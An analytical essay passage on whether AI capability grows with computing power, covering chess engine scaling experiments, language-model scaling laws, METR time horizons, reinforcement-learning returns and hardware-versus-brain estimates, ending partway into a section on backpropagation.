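| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column is the source of Thompson and colleagues' headline result, that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. It measures how closely the data follow the line, not how much improvement faster hardware would have produced alone. Software improved over the same years, so part of the 242 points may come from better programs. They acknowledge that their estimates include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

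Experiments in each field are cited as evidence that more computing power caused the improvements in performance. The US weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours to see what a computer twice as fast would achieve. Such tests show that computing power helps, but the regressions don't separate its effect from that of software.

The weather result is the most convincing of the three results from outside games. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and the slow returns have a clear physical explanation, because doubling a model's resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The protein result rests on five of about 200 papers, because the others didn't give enough information about computing power. Two of the five describe AlphaFold systems, which also introduced new methods. The drilling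 result comes from BP, the only one of four companies whose data the researchers thought usable. It also implies that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing power, a decline that could not have continued for much more than seven years.

### From Elo points to odds

An Elo rating has meaning only in comparison with another rating. If one player is D points above another, the expected odds in the stronger player's favor are

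10^(D/400)

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The gain of 242 points from ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4. For any increase in hardware H,

odds multiply by (H₂/H₁)^(242/400) ≈ (H₂/H₁)^0.6

When Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, the odds of winning rise as a power of computing power. The exponent is near 0.6 for chess and almost the same for Go. If hardware doubled every nine months, the odds of beating a fixed opponent would double about every 15 months. The same results therefore show a logarithmic relation when plotted as Elo and exponential growth, slower than that of hardware, when plotted as odds.

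Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing power has much weaker returns than economists' usual power laws would imply. When they fitted a power law to the Elo ratings themselves, they got an exponent of only 0.05. But the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change that exponent without changing any prediction about a game. The exponent of 0.6 for odds would stay the same.

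By the same conversion, an engine has to gain about 120 Elo points per doubling of hardware for its odds to double too. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted gives about 73 points, so the odds grow less than proportionally with hardware.

The chess line combines ratings earned against people with ratings earned against engines, which is another source of error. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) explains that an 1800 rating earned against people is not directly equivalent to an 1800 rating earned against engines.

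### One engine, many speeds

To isolate the effect of hardware, someone has to keep the engine fixed and change only its computing power. Hippke, a contributor to LessWrong, did this with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), and again in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). In the second experiment, the engine played a copy of itself that had half as much time, then that copy played one with half as much again, and so on for 12 halvings. Grouping the results in fours gives the following averages, with the corresponding exponent for odds:

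| Positions examined per move | Rating | Elo per doubling | Exponent for odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 | 1.9 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 | 0.8 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 | 0.2 |

When the engine had very little computing power, doubling it more than tripled the odds. At the high end of the range, a doubling improved them by about 15%. A single exponent of 0.6 therefore doesn't show how much the returns fell as computing power grew.

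Hippke also collected the engine's speeds on real processors, which allow a rough estimate of how strong Stockfish 8 would have been if it had been released in 1989 and never changed. With about 22 seconds per move, it would have been rated about 2550 on a 386 processor. On a 1995 Pentium, which was six times as fast, it would have reached about 2980, above world champion Garry Kasparov's 2860. A 1999 processor was 20 times faster again and would have added about 270 points. The next sixfold increase in speed, which reaches the highest speed in the experiment, would have added only about 50. By 2021, a desktop processor was about 90 times faster than that.

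This is a small example of the case where the software already exists. Growth was fast, then plateaued. The dates are approximate because Hippke had to adapt the engine for old processors and the oldest machines had little memory.

Draws are one reason for the plateau. When the neural-network program AlphaZero played Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Because each draw counts as half a point, the score was 64 to 36, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no amount of computing power can beat an opponent that makes no mistakes. The plateau may therefore be due more to the nature of chess than to the limits of hardware, and extra computation could keep improving results for longer in work without such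 a ceiling.

The point where the flattening begins is also uncertain. Hippke's first comparisons used only 100 games each, too few to measure a difference of 14 points reliably. An older engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that at about 1 million. The Stockfish project's test data, reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), show a milder decline. A 1% increase in speed added 2.1 Elo points in very short games, raising the odds by about 1.2%, and 1.4 points in games six times as long, raising them by about 0.8%.

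In the same data, running the engine on eight processor threads gave about 83% of the Elo gain from letting one thread run eight times as long. Chess search therefore divides fairly well among a few processors.

### Hardware's share

Hippke's experiments also show how far chess software had lagged behind hardware. Stockfish 8 needs fewer than 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could examine 200 million per second. The two programs did different amounts of work per position, but the gap is still very large. Hippke first estimated that a 1994 desktop computer running modern software could have matched Kasparov, then used measured speeds to revise the date to 1997. Desktop computers running the software of their day didn't reach that level until about 2006. Chess therefore had a hardware overhang of roughly ten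 years, during which better software could have produced a sudden jump at any time.

The reverse experiment gives old software new hardware. Hippke tried this with Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which showed that the software gap was large but not how large. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster over those years. Giving the old version eight times the computing power closed 189 points of the gap between the two. That was 50% of the gap on an independent rating list and 30% of the gap in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate differences. Hippke concluded that hardware accounted for 30–50% of the progress and software for 50–70%.

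The old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. Software contributed five doublings and hardware three, for a total of eight in eight years. A forecaster who assumed in 2013 that the software would stay fixed would have predicted only the three from hardware.

Over longer periods, hardware looks more important. AI Impacts found that it accounted for about half of the progress in both chess and Go, though the chess estimates are very noisy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites Adamczewski's estimate that hardware was about twice as important as software in the history of chess. It also describes a study of linear programming, a common method for planning and scheduling, in which researchers ran old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, while the software had improved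 ninefold on standard problems and about 50-fold on a harder kind. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that gains from algorithms were generally 50–100% as large as those from hardware.

Part of the disagreement arises because people compare chess engines at different levels of play. As the AI researcher Paul Christiano explained in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), some new software is better on any machine, but some is better only on a powerful one. The second kind of improvement shows up only when people compare engines at a modern level of play rather than an old, modest one. At the modern level, the old engine may look hopeless because its designers never intended it to use so much computing power.

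The less a doubling of hardware improves play, the more hardware a given software improvement is worth. Stockfish 12 began using a small neural network to judge positions in 2020 and gained about 130 Elo points in a single release. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts such gains into computing power with a rule from the Stockfish project, equivalent to 99 Elo per doubling. By that rule, the new release was worth about 2.5 times the hardware. At the 24 points per doubling that Stockfish 8 gained at its highest speeds, the same improvement would be worth more than 40 times the hardware.

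### Has intelligence kept up with hardware?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses these results to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that exponential growth in computing has brought linear improvement at best on almost any measure of performance, and his main evidence is Thompson and colleagues' five fields. Exponential growth in intelligence would be easy to expect, he observes, if intelligence instead grew in proportion to quantities such as processing speed and memory, which have been growing exponentially.

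He also gives a simpler argument that intelligence is not proportional to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he thinks few people would accept. He challenges anyone who disagrees to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and explain why growth on that measure would bring the abilities people expect of superintelligence, including designing better AI.

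Measuring progress by the odds of winning meets the first half of this challenge, using the same data. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, so their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every 3.2 years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), also from Thompson's research group, makes the general point that Elo is the logarithm of another measure, Bradley-Terry strength, which works like the number of tickets a player holds in a lottery for the win. Ten times the computing power multiplies a chess program's Bradley-Terry strength by about four.

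Another example comes from outside games. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that makes mistakes on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving its error rate raises its success rate per step only from 99% to 99.5%, but doubles the length of task it can finish at the same odds, to about 138 steps.

Thorstad also makes a mathematical error. He says that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. That is true of a logarithmic relation but not of a power law like the one for odds. He needs to show that the relation is logarithmic on the measure that matters, and he can't do this with an Elo chart because Elo is logarithmic by definition.

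His second demand is harder to meet. Computing power grew about 100-million-fold over the whole chess record, which multiplies the odds by more than 60,000 at an exponent of 0.6. Few people would say that chess programs became 60,000 times more intelligent, and those odds don't measure how good a program would be at designing AI.

Progress can also appear to stop because of how it is measured. *PAWN* (2026) puts the original Stockfish at 2747 Elo and Stockfish 18 at 3692. With that 945-point lead, the new version should score about 99.6% against the old one. Its rating could keep rising for decades, but its score against that opponent can rise by only another 0.4 percentage points. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues observe that a cheap smartphone can already beat any human at chess, so further progress makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat humans. Extra capability soon stops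 mattering for a job with a fixed standard, such as transcribing a recording correctly, but it may continue to matter for open-ended work such as research.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives a different reply to the argument that AI must have limited effects because hard problems need steeply increasing amounts of computation. It accepts that the gains are small, but argues that a slight advantage on individual tasks can have large consequences, and that these can compound. In chess, for example, a player with a lead of 24 Elo points has about a 53% chance of winning each game, if there are no draws. The same player has about a 72% chance of winning more than half of 100 games, and a 98% chance of winning more than half of 1,000.

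In a market or a war, then, a small return on computing power could still be worth paying for. Fogelson and colleagues add that when only the best performer is rewarded, as when companies compete for a single contract, a tiny advantage may be enough to win. But this reply concerns the value of being ahead of a rival. If both sides double their hardware, neither gains a lead, and the contest does not show how much more capable both have become.

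## What more computing power buys in neural networks

Researchers have repeated the fixed-engine experiment with neural networks, more systematically than anyone did in chess. The main difference is that a chess engine uses computing power to choose each move, while a neural network uses most of it in training, to learn from more text and set more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The finished software is therefore the training method, and extra hardware lets the same method produce a better network.

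### Scaling laws

To find a scaling law, researchers train the same kind of network at many sizes and plot each network's error against the computing power used to train it. For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the lowest losses achieved with each amount of computing power fall close to a straight line, so the loss roughly follows a power law.

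Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that

loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

where C now stands for training compute in FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. This formula can't hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero.

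Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. From more than 400 models they estimated

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A perfect model would still have a loss of 1.69. The other two terms are the reducible error, one due to the model being too small and the other to its having seen too little text. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one term against the other. With the best balance, both shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, with an exponent of

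(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Ten times the compute then removes 30% of the reducible error.

For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text, so its better results on a large range of tests came purely from knowing how to use the hardware.

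### Later corrections

Hoffmann's formula contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding one of the exponents had distorted its predictions, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The paper had also reported such narrow margins of error that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

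loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which gives these returns to training compute:

| Estimate | What shrinks | Exponent | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | whole loss | 0.050 | −11% | about 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible error | 0.154 | −30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible error | 0.178 | −34% | about 50 times |

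The correction also brought the formula into line with Hoffmann's other results, which call for about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this ratio held despite uncertainty of up to 15% in the sizes of the original models. But the ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers train some small models on far more text than the ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run.

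The form of the scaling law is not settled either. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas and, in most of its tests, predicts the performance of models outside the fitted range more accurately. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions.

The slow returns may be partly due to language itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent that describes how fast loss falls with more text. They used how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much each extra token of context helps to predict the next. The predictions matched experiments with two styles of transformer, though only on two fairly small collections of text. If the theory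 holds more widely, better chips won't change the exponent.

### From error to ability

At 10^24 FLOP, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.96, of which only 0.14 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 2.4%, to about 1.91. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.1% to 14.8%. These small gains multiply over a passage of 1,000 tokens, so the model trained with more compute assigns the whole passage a probability about 10^21 times higher. Neither the per-token gain nor the whole-passage gain shows whether the model can do anything new.

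Loss is an average over every token, so a model can lower it by getting better at common phrases without getting better at algebra. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss also doesn't measure how the correct token ranks against the others. Suppose a model always writes the token it considers most likely, and gives a wrong token a probability of 45%. Raising the correct token's probability from 20% to 40% lowers the loss considerably but leaves the answer wrong, while a further rise to 46% makes it right.

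A model's average error, or loss, can fall smoothly as the model grows while its performance on particular tasks changes in surprising ways. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that as models grow, performance on some tasks improves steadily, on others levels off, and on a few gets worse. On 66 tasks, a neural network they trained to predict accuracy was off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves.

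A forecaster could still define capability as the inverse of the reducible error. Capability would then grow as training compute raised to the power 0.178, so if compute doubled every nine months, capability would double about every four years.

### A broad index of ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is based on test results, measures ability more directly. For each test, a fitted curve gives the expected score of a model at each level of the index. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.

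Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 since reasoning models appeared. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, each tenfold increase accompanied a gain of about 9 points before reasoning models appeared and 20 after. A fixed relation between training compute and ability can't produce that change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to around April 2024 and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

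To get closer to the effect of hardware, one can compare models that a developer released together in several sizes. They share most of their software. If each model in a family also trained on the same amount of text, its training compute was proportional to its number of parameters, and Epoch AI's scores imply the following:

| Model family | Parameters | Index score | Points per tenfold compute |
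|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 3 billion | 87 to 107 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 to 32 billion | 107 to 119 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 98 to 114 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 115 to 125 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 billion | 125 to 129 | 5 |

The returns fall as the models grow, even on a logarithmic scale. Some of that decline occurs because the larger models aren't given more text, which leaves the data term of the scaling law unchanged. The scores are also uncertain, with a range of 104 to 121 for the smallest Llama 3.1 model. Still, 11 points is only about half of the 20 that leading models have recently gained per tenfold increase in training compute. Better software and longer reasoning probably account for much of the rest.

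### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability in units of human working time. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. This length is the model's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 218 days, or grown 3.2-fold a year.

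Growth has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, put it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. If horizons had grown threefold a year from the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, they would have reached about two and a half hours by then. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours, because METR (2026) has few tasks that the newest models fail. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, its horizon is 70 minutes.

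If the horizon is a power of training compute, the growth rates give the exponent. With 3.2-fold growth in the horizon and fivefold growth in compute, it is

ln 3.2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.72

With tenfold growth in the horizon it would be 1.4, and ability would be growing faster than training compute.

This calculation counts all the progress made over the same years as an effect of hardware. Figures collected by Epoch AI show that this can be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and had a horizon of 5 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took roughly 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and had a horizon of 54 minutes. The newer model used about half the training compute and could do tasks about ten times as long. It also reasons at length before it answers, which uses computing power that the training figure doesn't include.

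### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the two causes. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If the dependence is a power law with exponent γ, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

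where each growth rate is the yearly change in the quantity's natural logarithm. They estimated γ by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and got about 0.454. With the software fixed, ten times the compute would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and a nine-month doubling of compute would double the horizon every 20 months.

The equation also gives the rate of software progress, which is the growth that compute does not explain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With compute growing fivefold a year, hardware would account for about 56% of the growth in horizons and software for 44%.

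A second equation describes where the software progress comes from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more they discover with more of it, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experiments and training each take a constant share of a company's computing power, then the horizon grows in proportion to the growth rate of the whole:

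growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper uses an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β, which makes the overall multiplier 0.89. If computing power doubled every nine months, the horizon would then double about every ten months instead of every 20. Progress tracks hardware here even though the software keeps improving, because the researchers need hardware to improve it.

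Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its computing budget up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that a model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow period.

Several of the assumptions favor this result. The model treats computing power as the only input to research, so it rules out rapid software improvement by AI researchers on fixed hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If their number keeps growing at its recent rate, halving the growth of computing power slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

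The evidence for the power law is weaker. It comes from two model families, and most of the horizons are inferred from other tests rather than measured. A single exponent fits the data fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, but the curve bends down at the top. The largest models had too little training text for their size, and correcting for this reduces the bend. If the remaining bend is real, each increase in compute yields a smaller gain at higher levels, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

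### Software that needs large computers

Multiplying algorithmic efficiency (A) by compute (C) assumes that a better algorithm is equally valuable on every machine. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so that a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute used in 2012 for the same performance.

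Researchers removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 on small models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total gain at this scale stayed below a factor of 100.

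They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target for the loss to 29 at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gave a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and improvements that worked equally well at any scale contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the first two changes, which help mainly on large machines.

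This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale well, and the study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the exact factor. In a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might yield only a 20-fold gain, less than the study's 32-fold estimate for Moore's law.

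This partly supports the idea that software could be finished before the hardware it needs exists. Someone who had invented the transformer on small computers would have seen a modest improvement, and most of its advantage would have appeared later, as the computers grew and the design stayed the same. Records of AI progress would list much of that later gain as software progress. A forecast based only on hardware growth and the older design's returns to computing power would have been too low.

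The same result makes it harder to tell when the software is finished. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than others at small scale and better at large scale, so a laboratory with small machines might discard the right method. The software for human-level AI could then exist without anyone knowing until they had built the hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in one line:

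capability = min(A, C) × C

Suppose algorithms (A) are at 100 and compute (C) is at 10, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100, and better algorithms add nothing because there isn't enough compute to use the existing ones. Doubling C to 20 raises capability to 400. Until C reaches 100, capability grows as the square of compute, so it doubles twice as often as the hardware does. Above 100, capability is proportional to C. This example is an illustration, not a fit to data, but it shows that capability could grow faster than hardware even after the software is finished.

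Software progress might continue even if hardware stopped improving. As another explanation for Gundlach's finding, the same paper suggests that developers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With computers of a fixed size, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

### Running short of text

More hardware can improve a model only if there is enough data to train it on. Epoch AI has estimated the supply of high-quality training text at about 300 trillion tokens, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a training run of 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP, about 35 times the compute of Grok 4, needs 292 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that size around late 2027. Developers who train smaller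 models on more text would run out sooner. At 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the supply is enough only for runs of up to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Under the corrected scaling law, extra compute brings diminishing returns if nobody finds more text. Starting from a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on all 300 trillion tokens, a developer who uses ten times the compute on a larger model cuts the reducible error by 30%, which is close to the usual return. The next tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left, and the one after that 11%. No amount of hardware could remove more than about 54% of the original reducible error, because the rest comes from the shortage of text. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, so only the pattern deserves much trust.

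Developers can work around the limit by reusing text or selecting it better. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia more than three times over. Developers can also let the model learn from its own attempts.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems, and training makes the approaches that earned a reward more likely. Each attempt produces new training data, so the supply of human text matters less, though someone still has to provide problems and a way to check the answers.

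In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and R_max is its ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a tenth of C_mid brings 9% of the possible gain, ten times C_mid brings 91%, and a hundred times brings 99%. Beyond that point, more compute adds almost nothing unless something else raises the ceiling.

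*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with Khatri's results, reports that a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model, and then surpassed it. Extra hardware can therefore still help after one way of using it has stopped working.

The ceiling may be a feature of the test, as it was for win rates in chess. If a model's success rate starts at zero and the model could eventually solve every problem, the formula implies that its odds of success are (C/C_mid)^B. These odds keep growing as a power of compute while the success rate flattens out near 100%. A ceiling well below 100% would instead mean that the model would never solve some of the problems, even with more of the same training.

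Most developers may not see performance level off for some time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve and a simple logarithmic one both fitted its training runs almost perfectly, since the plateau usually appears only very late. Forecasts from these curves were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. Twice the compute is only one doubling, and a law linking progress to hardware growth would have to hold over many.

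Reinforcement learning also lets progress outpace hardware growth for a while, because it started as a small share of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 assumes that it used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. Depending on the initial share, that increase would have raised total training compute by only 9% to 82%. Developers can repeat such increases until reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, after which it can grow only as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expected the tenfold yearly growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027.

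## How much hardware is deployed and whether software came first

Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's training compute, its further growth depends on the total amount of hardware. The forecast depends on how fast that total can grow. It also applies only if the software arrives while computers are still too weak for human-level AI. By most estimates of the brain's computing power, the largest computers have been powerful enough for some time.

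### When computers passed the estimates

At the end of 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom forecast that the fastest machines would reach 10^14, Moravec's estimate for the brain, between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17, Bostrom's own upper estimate, in about 2015 or 2024, depending on the growth rate. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. On the standard supercomputer benchmark, IBM's Summit passed 10^17 in 2018 and Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Both of the speeds in Bostrom's forecasts were therefore reached within the dates he gave. From 1997 to 2018 the record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two rates he had assumed.

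AI researchers had to wait longer than the owners of the largest machines. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for this, which was about right for his lower figure. In 2017 Nvidia began selling a single chip, the V100, that could do about 10^14 operations per second, though with 16-bit numbers instead of the 64-bit numbers that supercomputer rankings use. Neural networks work well at the lower precision.

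Cost gives another way to date the same thresholds. Grace calculated in 2015 that computing power equal to Moravec's figure cost about $3 an hour, and that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. At 10^18 FLOP/s the price was $100,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, it would reach $100 in 2027, and the same method gives 2023 for 10^17. Recent chip prices provide a check. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 "bit-operations" per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number). Dividing by eight gives the number of 8-bit operations, and so the chip prices in the last column:

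| Operations per second | Largest computer passed it | Cost $100 an hour | Price of the chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2005 | about 2009 | $570 |
| 10^17 | 2018 | about 2023 | $570,000 |
| 10^18 | 2022 | about 2027 (forecast) | $5.7 million |

Moravec predicted $1,000 "brains" for the 2020s, and by his estimate of the brain, the chips now cost less than that. Grace's date of 2027 also looks reasonable. Under AI Impacts' assumptions, $100 an hour corresponds to a $2.6 million machine, and at the present rate of improvement the chips for 10^18 would fall to that price in late 2027. These prices cover only the chips and assume they run at their theoretical peak speed. A leading data center described by Epoch AI, built for Anthropic in Indiana, cost $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about four times as much per operation as the chips alone,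 which would delay the dates by three or four years.

### Enough to run a model, but not to train one

In 2005, the largest computer already met the lower estimates, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he again said he knew of none. Software seems to have been limiting progress. AI Impacts drew a similar inference in 2020, when it estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already matched the brain at the cost of a human worker. It reasoned that if hardware had passed that point without producing human-level AI, this would be some evidence that hardware is not so much more important than software.

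But the estimates of the brain's computing power leave out training, which today's AI systems also need. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce one token. At full speed, Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could have done that arithmetic for roughly 400 to 2,600 tokens per second. People think at about 380 words per minute, which Epoch AI converts to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight per second. So in principle Blue Gene/L could have run a model like GPT-5 at the combined thinking speed of 50 to 300 people, though in practice it would have been far slower because it was not designed for this work.

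Training the model on the same machine would have taken far too long. GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would have kept Blue Gene/L busy for almost 40 years. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 60,000 years.

For a system that learns, "the software" can mean the learning algorithm or the trained model. Giving researchers the finished GPT-5 in 2005 would have immediately created a hardware overhang. If they had received only its training method, progress would have been limited by hardware, because they would have had to wait for computers that could carry out the training. Anyone making the growth claim therefore needs to specify which of the two they mean, and estimates of the brain's computing power can't settle whether the claim holds if only the learning algorithm exists.

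### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the best historical case for software coming first. This training method calculates how much each parameter contributed to a neural network's error by working backward from the output through the layers. Several people had found versions of it earlier, but it became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Developers still use it to train the largest language models.

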